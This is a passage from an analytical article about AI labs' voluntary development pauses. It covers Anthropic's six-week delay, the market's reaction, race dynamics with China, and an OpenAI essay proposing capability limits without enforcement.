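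Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their initial price the week before, and they rose by 7% or 8% on the morning of the announcement. One morning's trading proves little, but it weakens any claim by Anthropic's competitors that their investors would object if they did the same.

It is much less clear that these steps gave the world any extra time. When one leading company stops for six weeks, the others can carry on, so the American lead over China hardly changes, and neither does the date when someone builds a dangerous system. Gan's model of competing companies predicted roughly this. Anthropic gave up some of its own lead, as Amodei had promised, but the case for racing included a promise that the United States would give up some of its lead. That would require a common rule for American companies, and none exists.

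The companies also set their own terms. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It describes its measures as experiments, and its waiting period is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants the law to require. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely, but outsiders can't check what the company believes.

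OpenAI's plan is looser still. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's November essay, Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They consider AI from "commercial, national, and human" perspectives and write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. The plan therefore aims to protect both the nation and humanity. Parekh notes that it has no role for the government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement, so it doesn't settle whether national or human interests should give way when they conflict.

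Meanwhile, the pace is still rising. A company that stops for six weeks and then works twice as fast as before is back on schedule six weeks later.
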